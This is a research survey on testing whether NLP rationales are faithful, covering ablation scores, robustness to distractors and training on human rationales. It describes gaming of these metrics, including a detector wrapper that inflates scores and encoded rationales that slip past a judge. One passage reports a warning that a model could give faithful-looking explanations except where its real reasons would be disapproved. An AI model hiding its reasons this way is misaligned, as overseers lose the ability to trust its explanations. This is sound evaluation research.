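No universal threshold separates a meaningful effect from a negligible one. The lead over random selection should exceed what chance would produce, and it should be large enough to matter for the intended use. To let readers judge both, a report of an ablation result should state:

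- **The model and task.** This includes the model's version, its accuracy, any prompt, and whether the test texts resemble its training data.
- **The removal operator.** It should say exactly what replaces the missing features and, if possible, give results for a second operator. For images, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods is highly sensitive to this choice.
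- **The selection.** Readers need the number or share of features, whether they form continuous passages, and the results at several lengths.
- **The score.** Sufficiency and comprehensiveness belong side by side, with the direction of each, any normalisation, and the model's output on an empty input.
- **The baseline.** The report should give the random score itself, the number of random selections per text, and how they match the rationale's length and shape.
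- **The size and certainty of the lead.** A win rate or *p*-value should accompany the actual difference in probability, with a confidence interval and the number of texts.
- **The spread across texts.** An average should come with the share of rationales that do no better than random, because a user will usually see only one of them.

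## When does a selection help the prediction, and when does it harm it?

A rationale can faithfully explain a prediction and still contain the feature that made it wrong. Suppose a classifier gives a scathing review of a Spielberg film a probability of 0.80 for "positive", and deleting "Spielberg" lowers this to 0.30. The drop of 0.50 is the comprehensiveness score, and it is strong evidence that the classifier relied on the name. But the review is negative, and deleting the name raises the probability of "negative" from 0.20 to 0.70, so the classifier would have been right without it.

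The change in the *predicted* class's probability is evidence about faithfulness because it measures how much the model relied on the selection. To judge usefulness, we need the change in the *correct* class's probability, which measures whether the selection helped the model get the answer right. The two changes are identical when the prediction is right. When a two-class model is wrong, they have the same size and opposite signs.

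Researchers often use "faithfulness" or "fidelity" both for tests against the true label and for tests against the model's own prediction. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives fidelity formulas that use the true label, while *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) counts how often the model's own prediction changes. *H-Sets* (2026) mixes the two, describing its faithfulness test as tracking accuracy as pixels are removed but summarising the result with a formula for the originally predicted class.

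*RAW-Explainer* (2025) distinguishes "phenomenon-focused" explanations, which support the true label, from "model-focused" ones, which account for the model's behaviour. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) likewise treats the choice of which behaviour to explain as one of three ways in which removal-based methods differ, along with how they remove features and how they summarise each feature's influence.

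### Sorting the cases

Average accuracy can conceal most of what a selection does. To see more, a tester runs the model on every case with and without the selection and sorts the cases by outcome. These are invented results for 1,000 cases with two classes:

| | Right without the selection | Wrong without the selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with the selection** | 710 | 90 (helped) | 800 |
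| **Wrong with the selection** | 60 (harmed) | 140 | 200 |
| **Total** | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

Removing the selections changes 150 predictions, although accuracy falls only from 80% to 77%. If 75 predictions had changed from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right, accuracy would have stayed at 80%, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the selections hardly mattered. With three or more classes, a prediction can also change from one wrong answer to another, so the tester has to count those cases separately.

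McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results like these, uses only the cases that changed. If removal were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would occur about 2% of the time. The test measures whether removal changes overall accuracy, so a split of 75 to 75 would give a null result even if the predictions depended on the selection. To check for dependence, the tester should compare the 150 changes with a random baseline.

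Each group of cases deserves a different inspection:

- In the 90 helped cases, the selected words may still be bad evidence. "Spielberg" helps whenever the review happens to be favourable, and those predictions could fail on new data.
- In the 60 harmed cases, a word that keeps recurring is a likely spurious cue. Some of the labels may also be mistakes.
- In the 710 cases that stay right, the probability may still have fallen a long way, or the complement may contain a substitute.
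- In the 140 cases that stay wrong, the complement may be misleading too, or the model may be unable to do the task.

The same table works for the opposite test, in which the model receives only the selection. A case is then "harmed" if the model answers correctly from the full text but incorrectly from the selection alone.

### Does selecting first protect against distracting text?

Models are usually somewhat less accurate when they read only a selection. On ERASER's film reviews, the score was about 0.92 with selected words and 0.97 with the full text. But a selector could also help by leaving out misleading text. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding a distracting sentence to the beginning or end of each input. For instance, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review. That sentence should not affect the beer's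 rating.

They compared an ordinary BERT classifier with two select-then-predict models. One, VIB, samples its mask during training, and the other, SPECTRA, computes its mask without any randomness. None of the models had seen such distractors in training. The table gives scores before and after the attack, as F1 for SQuAD (questions whose answer is a phrase in the passage) and as accuracy for the other tasks:

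| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Under attack, the select-then-predict models lost fewer points than the full-text model on four of the five tasks, but they were not always more accurate afterward. On SQuAD, the full-text model was still the most accurate because it had started so far ahead. On MultiRC, all three models ended within a point of each other. Selection clearly helped on beer reviews, but on FEVER it helped only VIB.

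On hotel reviews, selecting first made predictions much worse. The task was to rate cleanliness, and the distractors were sentences such as "My car is dirty." VIB selected "dirty" or "clean" from these sentences 98.5% of the time. When the adjectives were "old" and "new" instead, it selected them 50% of the time. The selector had learned to pick words related to cleanliness regardless of what they described, so it passed the distractor to the predictor and dropped much of the real evidence around it.

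Chen and colleagues also sorted the FEVER cases by what VIB had selected when the distractor came first:

| VIB's selection | Share of cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence but not the distractor | 32% | 91.1% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |
| The distractor but not the evidence | 22% | 73.6% |

These differences may partly reflect the difficulty of the cases, since a claim that is hard for the selector could also be hard for the predictor. Deleting the distractor from the selection and rerunning the predictor on the same case would measure the distractor's effect directly.

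The researchers also trained a version of VIB on human rationales. It selected the evidence in 88% of these cases, compared with 66% for ordinary VIB, but it also selected the distractor in 88%, compared with 56%. Its accuracy on FEVER fell by 8.8 points under attack, compared with 5.2 for ordinary VIB. Inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalising the model for selecting them raised the accuracy under attack from 81.4% to 86.1% for the version trained on human rationales, and from 82.6% to 87.0% for ordinary VIB.

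### Training on human rationales

A model can predict more accurately from human rationales alone than from the full passage. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that BERT answered 68% of MultiRC questions correctly when given the full passage and 74% when given only the question and the sentences that people had marked.

BERT's accuracy was 6 points higher with the human rationale than with the full passage, but this net gain combines larger effects in both directions. BERT answered 26% of the questions incorrectly from the rationale. It had answered 27% of those correctly from the full passage, so the rationale turned a right answer into a wrong one for about 7% of all questions. It must therefore have corrected the answers to about 13%.

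To use this in training, a model needs a selector that finds the rationales itself, and some of the selector's mistakes harm the predictions more than others. When Carton and colleagues deleted random words from the human rationales for MultiRC, the advantage over the full passage disappeared once about 40% of the words were gone. Adding an equal number of irrelevant words did much less damage. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the rationales had to keep more than 90% of their words to improve on the full text.

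They then compared 72 training configurations for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI:

| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Standard training on human rationales | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best configuration | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

The best configuration for each dataset improved on ordinary BERT, significantly on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI (McNemar's test). These gains may be overstated because each configuration was picked as the best of many. All three selected whole sentences, penalised the selector more heavily than standard training did for missing a human-marked word, or did both.

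The methods that improved accuracy also all labelled words as important or unimportant but let the predictor read every word. Their accuracy gains are therefore not evidence that the rationales became more faithful. Their selections also agreed better with human ones, but such agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Carton and colleagues tried training only on human rationales that were sufficient for the right answer, ignoring any from which the predictor got the answer wrong. Accuracy fell from 71.2% to 71.0% on MultiRC and by about a point on the other two datasets. They suspect that discarding rationales left too little training data.

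*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested a different kind of training on four small language models and 14 tasks. The training added a penalty when the attention in a model's last layer differed from the human rationale. Average F1 scores rose on 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. But the gains were consistent in only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task, five of them with BERT, and each estimate came from only three training runs.

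With human rationales, BERT's F1 score improved by 14% when recognising arguments about topics missing from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The rationales may have reduced its reliance on words specific to the training topics. But Pruthi and colleagues showed, using manipulated networks, that higher attention to the right words doesn't make attention a faithful explanation.

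Kamp and colleagues found no relationship between a rationale's sufficiency score and how much it helped in training, though they had expected rationales with low (good) scores to help most. For most of the models, the 10% of texts with the highest scores were classified correctly more often than the 10% with the lowest. They interpret this as a sign that sufficiency measures the influence of the surrounding text rather than the strength of the rationale.

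Part of the pattern follows from their formula, which uses the correct class instead of the predicted one. A score of 0.8 is possible only if the full text gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.8, so the prediction must be right. A score of −0.8 is possible only if that probability is at most 0.2, so the prediction must be wrong. Scoring the predicted class would remove this built-in link with accuracy.

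### Do more faithful explanations make better examples?

People also put explanations into prompts, as part of worked examples for a language model to follow. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether faithful explanations are more useful in these examples. The explanations are written sentences, not selected words. Four models, which are old by current standards, each received six examples with explanations that the model itself had written. The researchers chose the examples at random, by the highest faithfulness scores or by the lowest, using two measures of faithfulness.

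The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with random choice. The second row recalculates the averages without GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| | Most faithful, measure 1 | Most faithful, measure 2 | Least faithful, measure 1 | Least faithful, measure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | +0.010 | +0.009 | −0.035 | −0.041 |
| Without GSM8K | −0.003 | +0.011 | −0.032 | +0.028 |

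On average across the six benchmarks, faithful explanations seem slightly helpful and unfaithful ones more clearly harmful, but these averages depend heavily on GSM8K. Without GSM8K, the explanations that scored lowest for faithfulness on measure 2 helped more than those that scored highest. Even on GSM8K, choosing the explanations that scored highest on measure 2 raised one model's accuracy by 0.371 and lowered another's by 0.405.

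The two measures also disagreed on about half of the explanations, so either at least one of them is often wrong or they measure different things. The cause of any gain is uncertain too, because choosing a different explanation also meant choosing a different example question. And the examples were questions the model had originally got wrong, with explanations it wrote after seeing the right answer, so the explanations can't be faithful accounts of its original answers.

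Training a model to write a rationale before its prediction can make the prediction worse, even when the training rationales are good. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict dementia within five years from health records. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who later develops dementia above a random healthy control, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.734 for models trained to give only the prediction and 0.604 for models trained to write a free-form rationale first. A clinical expert had rated the training rationales highly for medical accuracy and for sticking to the patient's record.

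The order of the training text mattered more than its content. For one model, putting the prediction before the rationale in the same text raised ROC-AUC from 0.738 to 0.814. Another model was given the correct outcome when it generated the training rationales, but the trained model had to write its rationale without the outcome at test time. Su and colleagues think this mismatch contributed to the errors.

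Their best models with and without rationales also differed on far more patients than one would expect from the averages. The model without rationales made correct predictions for 74 more of the 853 people in the test. From their error counts, it appears that only the model without rationales was right in 119 cases, and only the model with rationales was right in 45.

### Finding the source of harm

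Three common selection errors can make a select-then-predict model get a case wrong: the selector picks a spurious cue, cuts off context that changes a word's meaning, or keeps too little of the evidence. A tester can distinguish them by editing the selection and running the predictor again. Editing the full text instead would let the selector choose different words, which would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the new selection.

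To check for a spurious cue, the tester replaces the suspect word with an equivalent. If replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name corrects the prediction, the original name caused the error.

To test for missing context, the tester restores the words around the selected ones. If the selector kept only "disappointed" from "I was not disappointed", adding "not" should correct the prediction. But in one of Carton and colleagues' examples from FEVER, missing context was not the only problem. The claim was that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., and the human rationale left out the fact that the company has belonged to Wanda Group since 2016. Their best model selected that fact but still judged the claim to be supported.

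A selection that is too short behaves differently. Suppose a favourable review mentions one fault and five merits, and the selector has room only for the fault. Restoring the words next to it won't help, but the prediction should improve as the tester adds the next-ranked words from elsewhere in the review. The tester should also add the same number of random words in a separate test. If they help just as much, the predictor may just be less accurate on very short inputs.

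With a post-hoc explanation, only a spurious cue can have harmed the prediction. The model read the whole text, so an explanation that is too short or lacks context can't have caused the model's error, though it can mislead a reader or get a poor sufficiency score.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

Even when a selection helps the model and the explanation is faithful, the model's reason may be wrong about the world. In Su and colleagues' study, the best model without rationales gave people with a history of delirium much higher dementia scores than people without one. A faithful explanation might therefore name delirium, but that would not show that delirium causes dementia, because early, undiagnosed dementia could have caused the delirium.

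Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that improving the model or the explanation can't establish that the explanation describes the real process. Accuracy tests compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither examines how the real process produces its outcomes, so even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation could work differently from that process.

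Oh and Jin accept the objection that a long record of accurate predictions gives us good reason to trust a model, but only for its predictions. A doctor can reasonably rely on an accurate risk score without knowing why it works, whereas a claim about what causes the disease needs other support.

An ablation test can seem to support the wrong inference that a feature contains information about the label by itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that removing a feature can lower accuracy because of how the features depend on one another. For example, the linear model for Hooker and colleagues' artificial data is less accurate without the twelve features it uses to cancel noise, although they contain no information about the label by themselves.

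The opposite mistake is also possible, as Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, demonstrated with simulated people who repeatedly chose among four options with changing rewards. Xie knew the rule behind their choices. In one condition, they chose the option with the best learned reward, apart from some random choices. Several neural networks learned to predict the next choice from earlier choices and rewards. Xie then replaced each person's rewards with someone else's, left the choices unchanged, and measured how much the prediction error rose:

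| Predictor | Error with the real rewards | Increase after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 0.356 | 2.067 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.392 | 0.194 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.412 | 0.458 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.463 | 0.084 |

Llama predicted almost as well as the true rule, but its error rose less than a tenth as much without the rewards. A researcher who tested only Llama might conclude that these people cared little about rewards, even though rewards drove nearly everything they did. The networks could predict well without the rewards because people's past choices contained clues about which options had been rewarded. A version of Llama trained without rewards had an error of 0.475, far below the 1.386 expected from guessing.

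A simple learning model with two fitted parameters had an error of 0.556, worse than Llama's, but its probabilities changed more like those of the true rule when the rewards were replaced. In a second task, with choices on a grid, Llama did better on both measures. Predictive accuracy did not reliably indicate which model's ablation results matched the real process. The size of the gap also depends on Xie's removal operator, which pairs people's choices with rewards that did not lead to them.

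Oh and Jin still think scientists can use faithful explanations of accurate models as a source of hypotheses. Delirium might be worth investigating as a cause of dementia if other medical evidence also suggests it. Researchers would have to study patients to find out whether it is a cause, for example by testing whether preventing delirium lowers their risk of dementia.

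## Can a rationale score well without being more faithful?

An ablation score depends on how a model handles incomplete inputs, so a developer can raise the score by changing that behaviour without changing how the model treats ordinary texts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* to test the two ERASER scores. Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being useful once people try to maximise it.

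### A wrapper that changes only the scores

Hsia and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on five ERASER datasets. As the rationale, they used the 10% of words that an explanation method ranked highest. They then trained another BERT model, the *case detector*, to tell whether an input was a whole text, a rationale or a complement, and which class the rationale was for. This is usually easy, because rationales and complements don't read like normal text. The detector and the classifier together form a wrapper with three rules:

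- For a whole text, return the classifier's own probabilities.
- For a rationale, give its class a probability of 1.
- For a complement, give the class of the missing rationale a probability of 0.

The paper illustrates this with a short film review. These are the probabilities of "positive":

| Input | Classifier alone | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| "I like this movie. The acting is great." | 0.7 | 0.7 |
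| Rationale: "like acting is great" | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Complement: "I this movie. The" | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and sufficiency improves from −0.1 to −0.3, with the same prediction and the same rationale.

On ERASER's film reviews, the wrapper raised attention's comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4. On BoolQ, it raised the comprehensiveness score for integrated gradients from 0.03 to 0.73. The detector recognised 99% of whole texts on average, so nearly all predictions stayed the same, and F1 fell by at most 1.5 points on any dataset.

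Attention rationales also stay the same, because attention scores come from a run on the whole text. But LIME runs the model on copies of the text with words deleted, so it could pick different words if the detector reacts to those copies.

The wrapper also raises the scores of random highlights. On MultiRC, it raised their comprehensiveness from 0.10 to 0.75. Attention, gradients and LIME scored between 0.26 and 0.31 without it, so a tester who compared these scores would prefer the random highlights.

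The scores accurately describe how the wrapped model behaves on incomplete texts, but we can't infer from them how it processes complete ones. Hsia and colleagues note that the method may fail if a rationale and its complement look like natural text. Training the classifier on masked inputs wouldn't be enough to stop the method, because a developer could still train a detector to spot the gaps.

### Why the two scores have a joint limit

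Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, then add the two scores. With ERASER's sign, the same total is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency:

$$[m(x) - m(x \setminus r)] - [m(x) - m(r)] = m(r) - m(x \setminus r)$$

The probability for the full text cancels out, leaving the difference between two probabilities, so the total must lie between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 when the model is certain of the class given only the rationale and assigns that class zero probability given only the complement. The wrapper produces this result whenever the detector is right. For LIME on BoolQ, the total rose from 0.16 to 1.00.

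The full-text probability, $c = m(x)$, determines how the total divides between the scores. Comprehensiveness can't exceed $c$, and sufficiency can't fall below $c - 1$. When the model is very confident, comprehensiveness therefore has plenty of room to improve, but sufficiency has almost none.

The paper reports a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and a sufficiency of −0.12 for wrapped random highlights on film reviews. The sufficiency figure can't be right. The classifier's average probability on whole film reviews was about 0.99, and probabilities can't exceed 1, so sufficiency can't be lower than about −0.01. The entire row is identical to the BoolQ row, so it is probably a copying mistake. The MultiRC figures are safer evidence about random highlights.

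### Passing a judge with a code

Hsia and colleagues also produced rationales that encode the prediction but pass EVAL-X, the separate judge that Jethani and colleagues designed to catch encoding. They counted how often each word appears in positive and negative film reviews. For each new review, they then selected the words that most strongly favoured the classifier's label. This method uses no information about the classifier except its label, so it can't show which words the classifier relied on.

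They set their own standard for detection, a drop of 10 points from the classifier's accuracy of 92.5%. In the paper's first version, Hsia and colleagues (2023) give the judge's accuracy for different numbers of words:

| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

With ten words, the code passes by only about a point. The judge's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across training runs, so the code would have failed with some of the judges. It passes more reliably with 20 words or more.

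Someone with access to the judge can pass with a one-word rationale by trying the words in the review until one makes the judge output the right label. To test the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four models to imitate the judge and combined their votes to choose the words. These rationales passed consistently only when they had at least 50 words.

The code passes the test because the selected words predict the label. Zheng and colleagues' hypothetical disguised selector would benefit from the same weakness in the test.

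### Training for the score

Few developers would build such a wrapper, but many researchers, in good faith, train models to score well on ablation tests. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues trained BERT to classify texts and select sentences as rationales. Their reward counts the predictions that stay the same when the model sees only the selected sentences, and subtracts those that stay the same when it sees only the unselected ones. It also penalises rationales that miss a target length. The model learned from human rationales as well.

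The table shows the share of test predictions that stayed the same, without and with the reward:

| Dataset | From selected sentences (higher is better) | From unselected sentences (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 85.1% → 97.4% | 85.1% → 83.6% |
| MultiRC | 81.7% → 82.3% | 69.2% → 67.0% |
| Film reviews | 94.8% → 96.6% | 92.2% → 91.3% |

Atanasova and colleagues call this a control experiment, because they expected training to improve what it rewards. Removing the selected sentences also left most predictions unchanged. On FEVER, one reason is that the model could judge 75.7% of the claims correctly without any document.

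With the reward, accuracy without the document fell to 73.9%, while accuracy with the document stayed about the same. On MultiRC, accuracy without the document fell from 63.5% to 61.4%. Because the reward did not target this drop, the drop is better evidence that the model had started to rely slightly more on the documents.

When the model was trained without human rationales, the reward lowered plausibility (agreement with annotators) on FEVER and MultiRC but raised it on film reviews.

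*UNIREX* goes further by training the classifier itself to get good ablation scores. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, combine four goals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p\mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}$$

The terms cover accuracy, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and similarity to human rationales, and the $\alpha$ values are their weights. The comprehensiveness term rewards the classifier for giving the correct class a low probability when the rationale is missing. A separate extractor ranks the words. No gradient passes through the choice of the top words, so in the basic design the comprehensiveness and sufficiency terms adjust only the classifier. The extractor learns from the human rationales, and the classifier adapts to the extractor's choices.

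Chan and colleagues also tried fixed ways of choosing the words. These are the results on film-review sentences:

| Choice of words | Trained for ablation scores? | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | No | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Random | Yes | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Words annotators marked | Yes | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Words annotators did not mark | Yes | 0.242 | 0.357 |
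| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Learned extractor | Yes | 0.319 | 0.167 |

After this training, random words scored higher on comprehensiveness than words chosen by integrated gradients did with an ordinary classifier. Marked and unmarked words, which are opposite selections, scored about the same. Accuracy on whole sentences stayed at 93% to 94%. Sufficiency was harder to raise with arbitrary words, so reporting both scores gives some protection against this.

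A high score after such training has two possible explanations. The classifier may have learned to base its predictions on the selected words, in which case the rationale is more faithful to the new classifier. Or it may have learned to make less confident predictions when words are missing, much as the wrapper does, and still process whole texts as before. Ablation scores can't distinguish between these explanations. A tester could instead edit a selected word in an otherwise intact review, such as by changing "superb" to "dreadful", and check whether the prediction changes.

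Chan and colleagues also tested the trained models on new datasets. Comprehensiveness on Yelp reviews was 0.265 with the learned extractor, compared with 0.069 for integrated gradients with the ordinary classifier. They conclude that faithfulness can carry over to unfamiliar data. But the classifier trained with random words scored 0.127 on Yelp, so at least part of the gain could come from a general sensitivity to missing words.

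### Choosing the rationale with the largest effect

A developer can also choose among rationales without changing the classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) proposed a method for this in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, which Namazov and colleagues later tested as ISR. For each text, the method considers rationales from six scoring methods, at different lengths, and as either scattered words or one continuous passage. It keeps the rationale whose masking changes the model's output most.

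The table compares it with the best fixed setting for each score, using normalised scores:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: fixed → chosen (higher is better) | Sufficiency: fixed → chosen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.54 → 0.57 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| MultiRC | 0.47 → 0.69 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| AG News | 0.28 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.61 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.15 → 0.51 |

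The gains in comprehensiveness are nearly automatic, because the method selects for almost the same quantity. It doesn't select for sufficiency, which was worse on all four datasets than with the fixed setting that had the best sufficiency. That comparison is a little harsh, since that setting is often poor on comprehensiveness. On Evidence Inference, for example, it used continuous passages and reached a comprehensiveness of only 0.55. The method's rationales were also shorter on average, which tends to hurt sufficiency.

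Choosing the rationale's length separately for each text can help when a fixed length cuts off something the model used. For "It's just incredibly dull", the fixed-length rationale was "incredibly", while the flexible one was "incredibly dull". But when a method tries many candidates and keeps the one with the largest effect, that effect is more likely to be partly an accident of masking. A fair random baseline would therefore try as many random rationales as the method tries candidates, and keep the best one.

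### Searching for the best possible score

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of a rationale, one could search directly for the ranking that maximises them. Zhou and Shah (2022) tried this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, with a RoBERTa classifier for film-review sentences. Their search works like the one Edin and colleagues used to find the limits of a score, and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

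Some tests are circular. *Occlusion* ranks words by the effect of deleting each one alone. One of the tests Zhou and Shah examined measures how closely a ranking matches the effects of single deletions, so occlusion gets a perfect 1.0 by definition.

To check their search against something other than a score, Zhou and Shah planted evidence in the data. They gave the sentences random labels, so that the original words were useless, and then added a word or short sentence that indicated the new label. In another version, they replaced common words, for instance using "a" for one label and "the" for the other. A classifier trained on these data has to use the planted words to be accurate. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, alongside the combined ablation score for the ordinary classifier:

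| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Added word | Added sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.720 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradients | 0.218 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

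When both classes had added text, the search had the best ablation score but found the planted words no better than LIME did. When only one class had an added sentence, the search found 92% of the planted words and LIME found 84%. In that case, deleting the added sentence turns the text into a normal example of the other class, so rationales that select the planted words score well. Deletion doesn't have this effect when both classes have added text, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better rationale.

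Zhou and Shah conclude that the usual worries about optimising these scores are largely unfounded, and they recommend the search to practitioners. Their results show that the search finds reasonable rationales, but they don't show that beating LIME on the ablation score makes those rationales more faithful.

### What if nobody optimises for the score?

Defenders of ablation scores can reply that the scores may still be informative when nobody is trying to cheat them. The same table allows a rough test of this, because only the search maximises the combined score.

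The reply holds for large differences. Every method beats random words on the ablation score and finds planted words more often than chance. LIME has the best ablation score of the ordinary methods and ranks first or second in each test with planted words.

Finer comparisons are less reliable. Plain gradients have by far the lowest ablation score, but they find more planted words than integrated gradients in all three tests. Plain gradients come last in one of three tests when evidence is planted in only one class. The planted tests use different classifiers from the ablation test, which could explain some of the disagreement.

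It is also hard to be sure that nobody has optimised a method for the score. Zhou and Shah say that researchers usually develop an explanation method by proposing an idea, scoring it against existing methods and publishing if it wins. This process favours methods that happen to suit the score, even if no individual method maximises it.

### Tests that are harder to inflate

Tests that use planted evidence are difficult to exploit because the explanation method isn't given the identity of the planted words. Zhou and Shah compare these words to the hidden labels in an ordinary accuracy test. But the tests cover only the kinds of evidence researchers can plant, in models they have trained for the purpose.

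*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) discusses this problem for the written reasoning of language models. It warns that a model trained to do well on a weak measure of faithfulness might give faithful explanations except where people would disapprove of its real reasons.

 

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small language models to prefer reasoning that did well on one faithfulness score, then measured whether other scores improved too. Among scores based on altering the written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, training on one score improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. By chance alone, about 36 of each 72 would have improved.

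Gains from training on a different kind of score carried over more consistently to other scores. To compute this score, researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. Training on it improved the text-based scores in 24 of 30 cases on one set and 23 of 25 on the other, where the researchers left out one training configuration. This is only an analogy for rationales, but it suggests that a score is a safer training target if computing it involves changing the model as well as the text.

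Another precaution is to validate a score before training on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checks whether its scores rank a more faithful model above a less faithful one, using an outside criterion that isn't used to compute the scores. Many scores can also be combined. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, which trains an explainer using ten faithfulness measures in one framework. The quirks of ten measures should be harder to exploit than those of one, but an independent check then requires a measure outside the ten.

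The same precaution works for rationales. If a developer trained or chose them by deleting words, a tester can replace words instead. An outside auditor can also keep the removal method secret until the test, so that nobody can train a detector for it in advance.

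## What changes when the selected items are hypotheses or concepts instead of words?

When a model bases its prediction on scores for statements such as "the review praises the cast", a tester can set one score to zero and leave the input intact. This avoids the broken sentences that deleting words produces. But the result depends on what a score of zero means and on whether the score measures what the statement describes.

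### Models that predict from statements

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had a language model write ten yes/no statements for a task and check every text against them. Logistic regression then predicted the class from the ten answers. One statement for sorting news articles was "Contains sports-specific terminology (athlete names, team abbreviations, league names)". Over 15 rounds, the language model replaced weak statements, based partly on how removing each one changed accuracy. On a credit-risk task with two classes, the method was 69.0% accurate, compared with 50.7% when the same language model classified applicants directly. On news articles, direct classification was more accurate (89.7% against 81.3%).

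Concept bottleneck models predict from scores for named concepts, such as "curved beak", and sparse versions use only a few concepts per input. *Clarity* (2026) describes a model that learns which concepts to switch on for each image, using clipped values like those in the continuous masks of Bastings and colleagues. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) score the image and each class name on every concept, multiply the two scores for each concept, and add up the five largest products.

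Other models choose among whole explanations. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) describes a system that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The system writes one explanation for each of the three labels, and a second network scores them. Kumar and Talukdar noticed that this network could identify an explanation's type from its wording and ignore its content, which is a form of encoding. So they also trained it to give low scores to explanations of the right type taken from other examples.

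### When zeroing removes exactly one term

In the simplest case, the gap between two class scores is a constant, called the *bias*, plus one term for each selected hypothesis:

$$g = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j s_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected hypotheses, $s_j$ is how well hypothesis $j$ fits the input, and $w_j$ is its weight. Suppose a film-review classifier has a bias of 0.2 and selects three hypotheses:

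| Hypothesis | Score | Weight | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review praises the cast | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| The review calls the story moving | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| The review complains about the pace | 0.5 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

The gap is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 2.4 in favour of "positive". If the tester sets the first score to zero, the gap falls by exactly 1.8, to 0.6. The other terms stay the same, so the tester could have read this result from the table without running the test.

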